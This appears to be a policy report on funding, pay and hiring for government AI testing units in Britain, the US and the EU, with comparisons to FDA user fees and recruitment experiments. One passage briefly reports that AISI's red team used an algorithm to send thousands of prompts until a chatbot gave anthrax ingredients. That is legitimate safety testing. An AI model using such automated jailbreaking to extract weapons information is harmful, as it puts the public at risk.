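| AISI, £66 million | One financial year |
| AISI, £360 million | Cumulative total over several years |
| AISI, £120 million | Added in October 2026, with no period stated |
| CAISSI, $10 million | One fiscal year |
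| CAISSI, $20 million | Each year from 2027 to 2032, in a bill before Congress |

Britain spends about eight times as much per year as the United States, according to the Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The New York Times compared Britain's multiyear total of £360 million (about $480 million) with a single year of American spending, $10 million, which makes the ratio look like 48 to one.

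AISI has more than 100 technical staff, about twice the 46 in the example, which is plausible for a body that covers more areas and does a lot of research. Its budget is more than three times the example's. Even if AISI employed 150 people at £150,000 each, they would cost £22.5 million, about a third of its annual budget. The rest presumably goes on computing, outside research and contractors. AISI also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth more than £1.5 billion, so a country without them might have to spend more to do the same work.

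HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, announces the extra £120 million but gives no period for spending it, so it is unclear how much larger AISI will become. The money would raise AISI's yearly budget from £66 million to £106 million if spread over three years, or nearly triple it if spent in one. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives the sum as about $161 million, which equals 16 years of CAISI's present funding.

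CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 50 people at the example's cost per head, with nothing left for computing. It also borrows experts from other agencies and the national laboratories, which may explain how it managed more than 40 evaluations, but those employers can call their staff back.

Members of Congress broadly agree that the sum is too small but not on what it should be. A bill that the House science committee approved in June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment and conceded that nobody could yet know the right amount. The example unit would cost about $25 million, which is slightly more than the bill would authorise and a quarter of what Obernolte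 proposed.

The bill's cap on special hires is a tighter limit than its funding. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on pay and appointment. In the example, testing one model takes 15 people. The centre could hire others on ordinary terms, but the bill also requires it to assess foreign models, track trends and help write standards. Obernolte also proposed an amendment to remove the cap, but withdrew it too.

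The EU has a different workload because it enforces a law. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission gained the power to demand access to frontier models. Three weeks later, on 24 August, the EU AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Staff then have to read the answers, notice what is missing and be ready to defend the next step in court.

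The same calculation can include enforcement. Suppose the office questions ten developers twice a year, each set of answers takes three people four weeks to review, and two investigations each occupy six people all year. With support staff, this adds about 22 people and brings the example unit to 80. Eight think tanks have asked for the EU team to grow from 36 people to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). That request is high compared with the example, though also doubling the test areas would bring the example to about 125. Thirty-six looks too few on almost any assumptions, although the comparison is rough because other parts of the AI Office share the work. AI Founders expects such a small team to act on complaints rather than check companies systematically.

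Britain may soon face a similar increase. The MPs' report recommends legal rights of access to models and compulsory reporting of incidents. According to Byrne, the Prime Minister has suggested that independent experts might be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Placing two people in each of five companies would take ten staff, half the number assigned to testing in the example. If ministers grant new powers without new posts, the unit will have to take staff time away from testing.

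### Yearly budgets and multi-year settlements

Congress funds CAISSI a year at a time. Legislators can therefore respond quickly when the work grows, and the centre has to justify itself regularly. But its managers cannot promise a researcher that a three-year project will have money in its second year. The House bill would only partly solve this, because an authorisation sets how much Congress may later provide, and Congress could provide less. The section creating the centre would also expire five years after becoming law.

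In a multi-year settlement, the finance ministry fixes a department's budget for several years at once. AISI reports "long-term resourcing commitments" alongside its yearly £66 million. These commitments make it easier to hire people and reserve computing time. But a sum fixed in advance may soon be too small. If the number of releases doubled in the second year, the example unit would need 26 more people and have no money for them. A sensible arrangement might combine a guaranteed minimum for several years with a reserve the unit can draw on when releases or incidents exceed an agreed number. Britain's October increase served a similar purpose, but it depended on the Chancellor choosing to act.

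### What drug-review fees have bought

A government can also charge the companies it oversees. The longest-running example is in the United States, where drug makers have helped pay for reviews of their own products since 1992. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was then taking more than two years to review a typical new drug, and companies and patients, including people with AIDS, wanted faster decisions.

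Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return promises to review most applications by a deadline, usually ten months for a standard drug and six for one that may be a major improvement. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum, which stops legislators from replacing public money with company money. The law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates the next set of targets with the industry before Congress renews it.

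The FDA had roughly 1,300 full-time posts for drug review in 1992 and well over 2,000 a decade later. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 review by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The fee for a full application has risen from $100,000 in the first year to more than $4 million, and fees now supply about two-thirds of the human drugs programme's budget.

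The money may not have had to come from companies. In 2003 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three colleagues examined what had shortened the reviews and found that the number of staff mattered, regardless of who paid for them. If they are right, Congress could have shortened reviews just as much by paying for the staff with taxes. Supporters of fees can reply that Congress had years to do so and did not.

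Critics argue that fees give the industry influence. A company pays whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee does not buy a favourable decision, but negotiating the targets gives companies a say in what the agency treats as urgent. The industry was paying for faster launches. For the first ten years the FDA could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval, and had to pay the staff who did that work from other funds. Congress did not remove the remaining time limits on such spending until 2007.

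The deadlines may also have affected safety. In 2008 Carpenter and two other colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs just before a deadline, and that those drugs were several times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some errors but stood by their main conclusion. The General Accounting Office found that the overall withdrawal rate changed little, from 3.1 per cent in the eight years before the law to 3.5 per cent in the eight years after. Economists led by Tomas Philipson estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most 56,000 lost to unsafe drugs. On this evidence the fees did more good than harm, but the accompanying deadlines carried a safety risk.

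An AI overseer could charge fees as drug regulators do without adopting their deadlines. Spreading the example unit's £19 million across 20 releases would make each fee about £950,000, well below the charge for one drug application. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money, so at least one developer sees some benefit in a better-funded tester.

A charge for each release would be a mistake where testing is voluntary, since companies could avoid it by submitting fewer models. Drug makers pay because they cannot sell a drug without approval, but neither AISI nor CAISI can block a model's release. A yearly levy, set by law according to revenue or computing power, would be harder to avoid. The EU's Digital Services Act sets a precedent by letting the Commission charge the largest online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income for their supervision.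 The AI Act, as passed in 2024, had no such fee.

An AI unit would have far fewer companies to charge than the FDA does. Hundreds of drug makers share the FDA's costs, so the agency does not depend much on any one of them. If three developers paid most of an AI unit's budget, one company's bad year or legal challenge could cut that budget sharply. Public money should therefore cover at least the permanent staff, with fees paying for work that rises and falls with the number of model releases.

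### How far AI tools can replace staff

AI tools could reduce the number of staff needed, and software already does part of the testing. The New York Times reported that when a chatbot refused to list the ingredients for anthrax, AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. AI models can also write test questions, grade answers, search long records of a model's behaviour for signs of deception, and summarise documents that a company hands over.

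Such tools may save fewer staff than expected. If they halved the length of a test but required 16 engineers instead of the example's eight, a unit with 20 releases a year would shrink only from 58 people to 56. With 40 releases, it would shrink from 84 to 68, because the engineers' work serves every test. The tools may therefore be more useful for keeping up with a growing workload than for cutting a small team. The engineers might need less time if they also used AI to write the software.

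An AI overseer also needs staff to check the AI tools it uses. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could make complex material much easier for officials and courts to understand, but only if agencies audit the systems they use. He proposes that an agency keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, its test results and every change of version. He is writing about the US government as a whole, where agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI even as the administration was cutting expert staff. An overseer that adopted AI while cutting experts could lose the people able to tell when its tools were wrong.

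A unit that uses one model to grade another should record the versions it uses, because scores may change when the grader is updated even if the tested model has not changed. After an update, staff would have to regrade some old tests before comparing new results with those from earlier years. They should also read a sample of the answers themselves, including some that the grader passed, since checking only the answers it flagged would not reveal the problems it missed.

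The best tools come from the companies the unit oversees. A developer could raise its prices, withdraw its model or change it without warning. A model used to grade another may also share its weaknesses, especially if the same company trained both. And a unit that used one company's online service to read a rival's confidential documents would be sending that company the rival's secrets.

Running an open-weight model on government computers avoids the problems of supply and secrecy, but open models are somewhat less capable than the leading closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This delay hardly matters for summarising documents or grading routine answers, but it matters a good deal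 when the unit wants to know what the most capable attacker could do today. For that work, the unit will still need the companies' own models and people skilled enough to judge the results.

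## Setting pay against what AI companies offer

The example unit's budget allows £150,000 a year for each person, including overheads. That is generous by civil service standards, but OpenAI spends several times as much on its average employee. Civil service rules also stop most managers from bidding against a company for a particular person.

A civil servant's pay depends mainly on the grade of the post, and little on what another employer would pay the same person. Each grade has a pay band. In Britain, departments set the bands for all but their most senior staff, within central limits on how much average pay can rise each year. The AI Security Institute advertised a job running projects on pay and retention (*AISI Pay and Reward Lead*) at a salary of £44,620, and said new entrants should expect to start at the bottom of the band.

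Pay bands make salaries predictable and favouritism harder. They work reasonably well when private employers pay slightly more, because a government job also brings security and a good pension. But AI companies' offers can rise severalfold within a few years, while the bands rise by a few per cent a year. Promotion is the usual way to a higher salary, but the higher grades generally involve managing people, so a department that promotes its best researcher may get less research done.

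### AISI's technical allowance

The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps the civil service pay bands and adds a technical allowance, paid on top of base salary for scarce technical skills. The table gives the figures from *Misuse Red Team*, an AISI advert for research scientists and engineers with a deadline of 30 September 2026. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97 per cent of base salary.

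| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | about £21,600 |

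At level 7, the allowance makes up nearly half of the £145,000 salary. The pension contribution applies only to the base, so it is worth 15 per cent of the total salary, rather than the £42,000 or so it would be if it applied to the whole amount. The allowance is otherwise ordinary pay, and the AI Security Institute assures applicants on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that they can spend it as they like.

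An earlier advert, listed in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, offered the same £145,000, split into a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount. Staff at the top level gained about £1,700 a year in pension contributions but no extra pay. Staff with an allowance can therefore miss out on the pay rises that other civil servants receive, unless someone decides to raise the total.

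Treasury guidance from 2018 required a minister to approve new salaries of £150,000 or more, which may be why the pay scale stops where it does.

This is high pay for the public sector. In October 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a senior scientist to work on language models, according to its *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*. AISI's top researchers can earn more than its director. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, an advert from June 2026, gives a range of £100,000 to £162,500 for jointly leading about 200 staff. The maximum is about the same for a Cabinet Office director who promotes the use of AI across departments, according to Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026). But the directors' pensions cover their whole salary,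 which narrows the gap with AISI's top researchers.

### Salaries and shares at the companies

A frontier developer usually offers a salary and equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to them. Equity normally vests over about four years, so employees receive it in instalments and lose any unvested part if they leave.

Company salaries alone exceed AISI's pay scale. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised salaries of $300,000 or more, before equity, for research engineers in San Francisco. The top level of AISI's scale is worth about $195,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used.

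Equity makes a much bigger difference. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee, across a workforce of roughly 4,000. That is nearly eight times AISI's top salary, excluding cash pay. A few very large grants probably raise the average above what a typical employee gets. But the average also includes people who do no research, and a good researcher may get much more.

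The largest offers are far higher. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale and that the terms were more complicated than a signing bonus.

Rising valuations can also make an ordinary share grant worth millions. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. Shares worth $100,000 at the first valuation would be worth $22.5 million at the second, or about $11 million if new share issues had halved each holder's stake. Someone who joins now cannot expect another 225-fold rise, and the shares could fall. But employees can sometimes sell their shares before a stock market listing. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI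 staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors.

No public body could match these packages for a whole team. Paying AISI's hundred or so technical staff £1 million each would cost £100 million a year, about one and a half times its £66 million budget. But a government could afford to pay more for a few posts. An extra £150,000 a year for each of the ten hardest jobs to fill would cost £1.5 million before employer's taxes, about 2 per cent of the budget.

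### American exemptions from the normal scale

Most white-collar federal employees in the United States are on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades with ten steps in each. Staff who do their jobs acceptably move up the steps automatically, but it takes 18 years to get from the first to the tenth. The government adds a supplement in expensive areas, but salary including the supplement is capped at $197,200 in 2026. The cap is tied to the pay of senior political appointees, which Congress is reluctant to raise. In the San Francisco area, staff in the top grade reach the cap by their third step, so the remaining seven steps don't raise their salary.

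NIST, where CAISI began, has used broad pay bands instead of these grades since 1988. Its managers can start a specialist at a higher salary, but the maximum is about the same.

Special rates are the most common exception. The federal Office of Personnel Management can approve higher pay for occupations that agencies struggle to fill, and it has done so for some IT staff. The same cap still applies, so special rates help agencies compete for junior engineers but do very little for senior ones.

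For a post that needs exceptional expertise, an agency can ask for critical pay. The salary can then be as high as a cabinet secretary's, $253,100 in 2026, or higher with the President's written approval. The law allows only 800 such posts across the government, which is plenty for a small AI unit if it can persuade the personnel agency that its testers deserve them more than other agencies' doctors and scientists do.

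The closest precedent for a separate AI pay scale is at the Department of Homeland Security. In 2014 Congress let the department design its own system for cybersecurity staff, which pays people for their skills rather than the grade of their post. At its launch, salaries could reach $255,800, or $332,100 in limited circumstances. But the department did not start hiring under the system until November 2021. A government that needs AI testers now would do better to borrow an existing pay system than to wait seven years for a new one.

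#### The financial regulators

Congress went further for bank regulators. In 1989, after hundreds of savings and loan associations failed, it let the main ones set their own pay. Each must try to keep its pay comparable with the others', which discourages them from hiring away one another's examiners.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock market, stayed on the normal federal pay scale until 2002. About a third of its staff left between 1998 and 2000, according to the General Accounting Office. The dot-com boom contributed by raising what law firms and banks would pay, but the commission was also losing people to regulators that Congress had already exempted from the scale. Congress then exempted the commission too.

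The financial regulators resemble AI overseers more closely than other agencies do, because they too need people whom a rich industry wants to hire. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority similarly set their own pay outside the civil service scale. The main drawback of exempting one agency is that it can draw staff away from others. If CAISI could pay $300,000 and the national laboratories could not, it might recruit the experts it now borrows from them.

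The House bill's exemption would be much smaller, covering only 15 special hires. That might be enough for the most senior technical posts, but the engineers under them would stay on the ordinary pay scale.

### The EU's temporary and contract staff

The European Commission can hire specialists as temporary staff on the same grades as its permanent officials. The graduate grades run from AD5, which starts at around €6,000 a month, to AD16, so the Commission can place an experienced scientist fairly high.

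The Commission can also hire contract staff, on a lower scale that runs from roughly €4,000 to €9,000 a month for graduate-level posts. The EU AI Office offered these contracts when it advertised for technology specialists in 2024. The pay is better than those figures suggest, because staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and most of those who move from another country receive a 16 per cent supplement. But contract staff at the Commission's headquarters can generally stay for no more than six years, and they work under the supervision of officials or temporary staff. Someone who has led a research team may not accept those terms, whatever the salary.

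### What experiments show about pay and motivation

One objection to raising pay is that it attracts people who care more about money than about public service. Economists have tested this by varying what real recruits hear about a job.

#### Mexico: a higher salary

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican federal programme that was hiring 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. The programme randomly assigned salaries across 106 recruitment sites, offering 5,000 pesos a month (then about $500) at 65 sites and 3,750 at the other 41. The 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam on reasoning, personality and motivation for public service.

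The sites with higher pay attracted 26 per cent more applicants, though the difference was not statistically significant. Pay had a clearer effect on who applied. Applicants at the higher-paying sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test. They also scored higher on public service motivation. Applicants for a government job have a reason to sound public-spirited on the questionnaire that measured this, but they had the same reason at both kinds of site.

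Higher pay also made selected candidates 35 per cent more likely to end up in the job, largely because recruiters got back in touch with more of them. Combining the two effects, Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that a 1 per cent rise in pay increased the supply of recruits by about 2 per cent.

#### Zambia: the promise of a career

Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020), in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, varied whether job posters promised a career, without changing the pay. In 2010 Zambia's government was recruiting two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. Posters in some districts invited people to "gain skills and boost your career", while those in others read, "Want to serve your community?" Neither poster gave a salary. Everyone hired then received the same information about careers and trained together for a year, so later differences in their work should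 reflect who had applied, not what the posters had promised.

The career poster attracted applicants who were, on average, more able and less public-spirited. But the most able applicants were equally public-spirited under both posters, and the selection panels mostly chose them. Workers recruited with the career poster made 29 per cent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 per cent.

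Ashraf and colleagues explain this by noting that able people could earn more elsewhere, so those who still apply for a modest job in a village probably care a good deal about the work.

#### Uganda: high pay as a signal

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) describes a case in which advertising higher pay did harm. BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation, was recruiting women to visit households, give health advice and sell products such as soap and pain relievers. The job took about 15 hours a week, and earnings varied so much that recruitment leaflets could truthfully describe them in different ways. Some women read that they would earn up to 200,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $59), some up to 30,000, and some at least 7,000 (about $2).

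J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that an average of three women applied for each vacancy in the high-pay group, compared with two in the low-pay group. But advertising the higher figure also made women 6.9 percentage points more likely to think the job put earning money before improving health, and women who had volunteered in health before became less likely to apply. After two years, recruits from the high-pay group were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit, and had done fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers than recruits from the low-pay group. Some of the high-pay recruits may simply have been disappointed by what they earned.

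#### Why the results differ

The Ugandan women knew little about the job and used the pay figure to guess what it involved. The highest figure was also almost 29 times the lowest, which suggests a different job, whereas the higher Mexican salary was only a third above the lower one and looks like a better version of the same job.

Selection also mattered. Zambia's panels could pick the ablest people from their pool, and in that group talent and public spirit went together. BRAC's recruiting officer in Uganda had much less choice, with two or three applicants per vacancy. With a larger pool, the officer might have found someone both able and committed even in the high-pay villages.

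Recruiting better people is also not always the best way to improve a service. In Sierra Leone, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues found that financial incentives and monitoring by the community mattered, while changes to recruitment had little effect (*Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*).

#### How far this applies to AI specialists

The Zambian explanation probably applies best. A researcher who turns down a million dollars a year for £145,000 must have a strong reason besides money. Raising the salary to £200,000 probably wouldn't fill AISI with people who only want to get rich, since they could still earn far more at an AI company.

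Higher pay can't be assumed to have as large an effect at AISI as it did in Mexico. Both salaries offered there were good by local standards, and applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos in their last jobs, which was between the two offers. Only 14 per cent of them had a job when they applied. Raising AISI's top salary by a third, to about £193,000, would still leave it below the starting salaries in many of Anthropic's adverts. That raise might do little to attract people choosing between AISI and a frontier developer, but it could matter much more to academics and to engineers at ordinary technology companies, whose pay is closer to AISI's.

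The warning from the Ugandan experiment applies less to AISI, because applicants can read its research and talk to people who work there. It matters more for a government's first AI unit, which applicants know little about. Such a unit should probably describe the work first, but still state the salary. BRAC responded to the experiment by stressing volunteering and playing down the money. That would work badly for a full-time job in London, where recruits need to know whether they can pay the rent.

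None of these experiments involved people who could earn ten times as much elsewhere, and none measured whether better-paid officials stand up to a powerful company.

### Fairness to colleagues and public reaction

AISI's pay lead earns £44,620, close to the £47,355 base salary of a level 4 researcher at the institute. A technical allowance brings the researcher's total pay to between £85,000 and £95,000, about twice what the pay lead earns. The pay lead's duties include working on that allowance, and the job may be just as demanding as the researcher's.

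The usual defence is that companies compete much harder for the researcher than for the pay lead. That is reasonable while it remains true, so a unit should compare its allowances with the market every year and be prepared to cut them for new recruits if the shortage eases. The unit also needs this evidence for legal reasons. In Britain, an employer that pays a man more than a woman for equal work must show that something other than sex explains the difference. A skills shortage can count if the employer can demonstrate it.

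An allowance has advantages over a new, higher grade because it leaves everyone else's pay alone and managers can limit it to posts that need it. Deciding which posts qualify will always be awkward, though. A lawyer who understands model testing, or a security officer who protects a developer's secrets, may be as hard to replace as an engineer. If a unit gives allowances only to people who write code, it may lose others it needs just as much.

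Public reaction is a more serious risk for individual salaries than for the total. If all of AISI's hundred or so technical staff received the largest allowance, the allowances would cost about £7 million a year, or 11 per cent of its budget, and most staff receive less. But the British government has for years published the names and pay of senior officials who earn £150,000 or more, and newspapers often compare their pay with the Prime Minister's. A minister's decision to pay a 25-year-old engineer £300,000 would probably make headlines.

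The best answer to such a headline is probably a pay policy published before the appointment. It would state how many posts can exceed the normal pay limit and what evidence of outside offers managers need. Secret individual deals would be worse, because colleagues tend to find out about them.

### What mission and access can make up for

AISI competes for researchers with more than pay. It offers them early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, and a direct line to the Prime Minister's office. They can publish and work with outside groups, and they have no product to ship. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, said working with policy and civil service experts as well as technical ones was "extremely motivating".

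This persuades some people. The New York Times found that many staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages to do what some called a government "tour of duty". Xander Davies, who leads the red team, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. AISI has hired more than a hundred technical staff at these salaries, which it could not have done if they cared only about pay.

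But knowing who joined doesn't tell us how many others refused. AISI's advert for a pay lead describes pay and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technology officer, and mentions "non-standard reward approaches". This suggests that its managers don't think the mission alone makes up for lower pay.

Companies can also offer some of the same attractions. A safety researcher at Anthropic can see how a model is trained, unlike AISI's researchers, and may be able to get a fault fixed the same afternoon. AISI's advantage is that its staff can tell a government what a company would prefer not to disclose. The early access AISI promises depends partly on developers, who can withdraw their models, as AISI found in September 2026. If that happened often, AISI would lose one of its best recruiting arguments as well as the test results.

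Relying on recruits to take a large pay cut also narrows the choice of candidates. People with savings or without children can accept one more easily, and so can people who already believe that AI is extremely dangerous. A team made up mostly of people with that belief might be excellent, but companies and sceptical ministers could accuse it of having prejudged the risks. Paying enough to support an engineer with a family and a mortgage would help a unit recruit people who are less sure how dangerous AI is.

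Governments may find it harder to keep staff than to recruit them. Someone who gives up $1 million a year has given up $2 million after two years, and the loss keeps growing as former colleagues' shares vest. A government could offer a retention payment that staff receive only after two or three years. Paying £50,000 to each of ten people would cost £500,000, which is less than the cost of replacing several of them if their successors needed a year to become useful. The payment would not come close to matching the shares, but it might persuade a tester who already wants to stay to do so for one more generation of models.

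## Recruiting and selecting technical staff

Better pay helps only if the candidate is still available when the offer arrives. Pahlka testified to senators in 2024 that experienced technologists who wanted to work for the government were stuck in hiring processes that could easily take nine months or longer. She blamed these processes, not lower pay, for losing many willing recruits.

### From approval to first day

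Suppose a US agency wants to hire someone to test how well AI models can hack. Most federal jobs are in the competitive service, where candidates must go through an open competition. Since October 2025, a committee in each agency has had to approve every vacancy before it can be filled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025). After approval, staff list the job's tasks and the skills needed for them, then post an announcement on USAJOBS, the government's recruitment website.

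Some good candidates never apply, because the announcement doesn't describe work they recognise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) lists outdated job descriptions as a common problem. The administration's hiring plan of May 2025 added four essay questions for most professional posts. One asks how the applicant would advance the President's executive orders, which may put off people who want politically neutral work.

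Human resources (HR) staff then decide who is qualified. When Pahlka testified, they did this for 90 per cent of open announcements using only résumés and applicants' self-ratings. Applicants who knew the system copied phrases from the announcement into their résumés and rated themselves "master" at everything. Managers often received a list with nobody suitable on it and started again, and about half of all hiring attempts failed.

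This kind of screening can also reject excellent people. Pahlka (2024) describes the case of Jack Cable, who beat 600 other security researchers in a 2017 Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software. The team that ran the contest encouraged him to apply for a job. His résumé named the programming tools he used, but the HR officer didn't see how they matched the job announcement's general language about computer projects, and rejected him at the first stage. When the team intervened, HR advised him to sell computers at Best Buy, an electronics chain, for a few years and then reapply. He got the job only after increasingly senior officials stepped in.

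AISI hires more like a technology company. According to its *Privacy policy*, it handles research applications on a commercial recruitment platform, then moves successful candidates to the ordinary Civil Service Jobs website to finish the process.

| Stage | US competitive service | AISI technical post | Why candidates drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job description | Job analysis, then a USAJOBS announcement | Advert for a particular research team | They don't recognise the work |
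| Screening | Résumé, essays and questionnaire | CV and short written statement | HR staff misread unfamiliar experience |
| Assessment | Varies; about a third of announcements include a test | One or two skills tests and two to four interviews | Another employer decides sooner |
| Nationality | US citizens, with few exceptions | Almost any nationality, with visa sponsorship | They are ineligible |
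| Security vetting | Depends on the post | Depends on the post | They have lived abroad, or can't wait |
| Offer to first day | 46 days on average | No published figure | They accept another job |

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) aims to cut the average federal hiring time from 101 days in the 2024 financial year to 80, according to its plan *Chance to Compete Act of 2024* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists divides the 101 days into 55 from the manager's request to the candidate's acceptance and 46, nearly half, from acceptance to the first day at work.

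In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Civil service workforce* (2023) reports that hiring took an average of 100 days from the advert to the end of basic checks. In *Civil Servants*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Gould (2024) reported departmental medians of 25 to 69 days for posts below the senior civil service. A few very slow cases raise an average but hardly affect a median, so the gap between these figures doesn't show that hiring has sped up by that much.

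All these figures cover only successful hires. If an agency finds nobody suitable on its first list of candidates and its second attempt takes 101 days, the post may have been empty for twice that long.

### Letting specialists choose specialists

The remedy with the best quantitative evidence is to let specialists in the job decide which applicants are qualified. In 2019 the US Digital Service, a team of technologists based in the White House, tried this with OPM at two departments that were hiring IT specialists. Specialists and HR staff agreed on what a recruit had to be able to do from the first day. The specialists then read two or three pages of each applicant's work history and interviewed the promising applicants by phone. Only applicants who passed that interview and a second one counted as qualified.

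The order of the steps mattered because US law gives many military veterans priority among qualified applicants. When applicants rate themselves, that priority can put people who can't do the job at the top of the list. In the pilots, HR staff applied the priority after the interviews. Veterans kept their advantage but had to pass the interviews first, and several did.

The U.S. Digital Service's *SME-QA Hiring Pilot Final Report* (2019) compares the results with the departments' earlier hiring.

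| Department | Method | Qualified | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services | Usual | 124 | 3 |
| Health and Human Services | Specialists | 36 | 7 |
| Interior | Usual | 73 | 0 |
| Interior | Specialists | 25 | 13 |

Managers chose 20 of the 61 people whom the specialists passed, while under the usual method they chose 3 of 197. They made their first choices within 11 to 16 days of receiving the lists, compared with a government average of 37 days.

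The comparison is rough. Interior's earlier figures come from a single hiring round, nobody assigned vacancies to the two methods at random, and the US Digital Service both managed the pilots and evaluated them. The main measure was whether managers chose people from the list, which suggests that they trusted it but does not show that the recruits did the job well. Preparing the lists was also slow, taking three and a half months in one department and two and a half in the other, so the method probably saves time mainly by avoiding failed rounds.

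Assessment by specialists held up reasonably well when more agencies used it. The U.S. Digital Service's *Results* covers 17 rounds with 6,450 applicants. Specialists passed 933 of them, agencies selected 406, and 274 accepted. At those rates, the example unit would need about 470 applicants to fill its 20 testing posts. About a third of those selected did not accept, so even with better assessment, agencies would still have much to fix at the offer stage.

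Assessment also takes specialists away from their own work. Each pilot round took 57.5 hours from each of eight specialists, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Round One Pilots*. That is 46 hours per person selected, so choosing 20 testers at the same rate would take 920 hours, or about 23 weeks of one person's time. Even so, a round that produced ten hires cost about $3,350 per hire, compared with a benchmark of more than $10,500 for federal agencies.

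More than 100 to 200 applications would have overwhelmed the specialists, so both departments stopped accepting them at midnight on the day the total reached 100. That took only two days, so the limit favoured people who applied quickly or knew about the job in advance. An AI unit that wants to reach researchers outside government would do better to keep the advert open and recruit more assessors.

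A government's first AI unit may have no specialists who can assess candidates. It could borrow some from universities or another country's institute for the first round of hiring, then have the first recruits assess later candidates. Borrowing them from a frontier developer would let a company help choose its own overseers. The unit should also be careful with take-home coding tests, which AISI uses for some posts, because AI models can now write much of the code. Candidates would find it harder to fake their skills in a live interview about how to attack a particular model.

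US agencies are gradually giving up self-rating by applicants. Since 30 September 2025 they have been unable to use it to rank applicants for most jobs, though they can still use it to check minimum qualifications. In the first quarter of 2026, 34.3 per cent of their open announcements included technical or off-the-shelf tests. But OPM's standard tests cover general abilities such as reasoning and reading, which won't identify a good red-teamer, and agencies report gaps in the tests available for highly specialised jobs. OPM is still working out how to measure whether the tests lead to better recruits.

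### Faster legal routes

Direct-hire authority lets a US agency appoint qualified people without ranking them or applying veterans' preference. OPM grants it where there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need, and did so for several AI-related jobs after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. OPM's *Guidance on Use of Hiring Assessments when Utilizing Direct Hire Authority* (2026) still requires agencies to assess direct hires with valid, job-related tools.

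The excepted service consists of federal jobs outside the competitive hiring rules. Agencies can largely design their own selection process for these jobs, though veterans' preference generally still applies. The House bill's 15 special hires for CAISSI would similarly be exempt from the ordinary appointment rules.

Both routes very likely save time because they remove steps, but the evidence is mostly counts of people hired. Without a comparison, those counts can't show how many recruits would have come anyway. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 26 per cent of federal hiring managers in 2024 didn't know about the hiring flexibilities open to them. Telling them would be easier than passing a new law.

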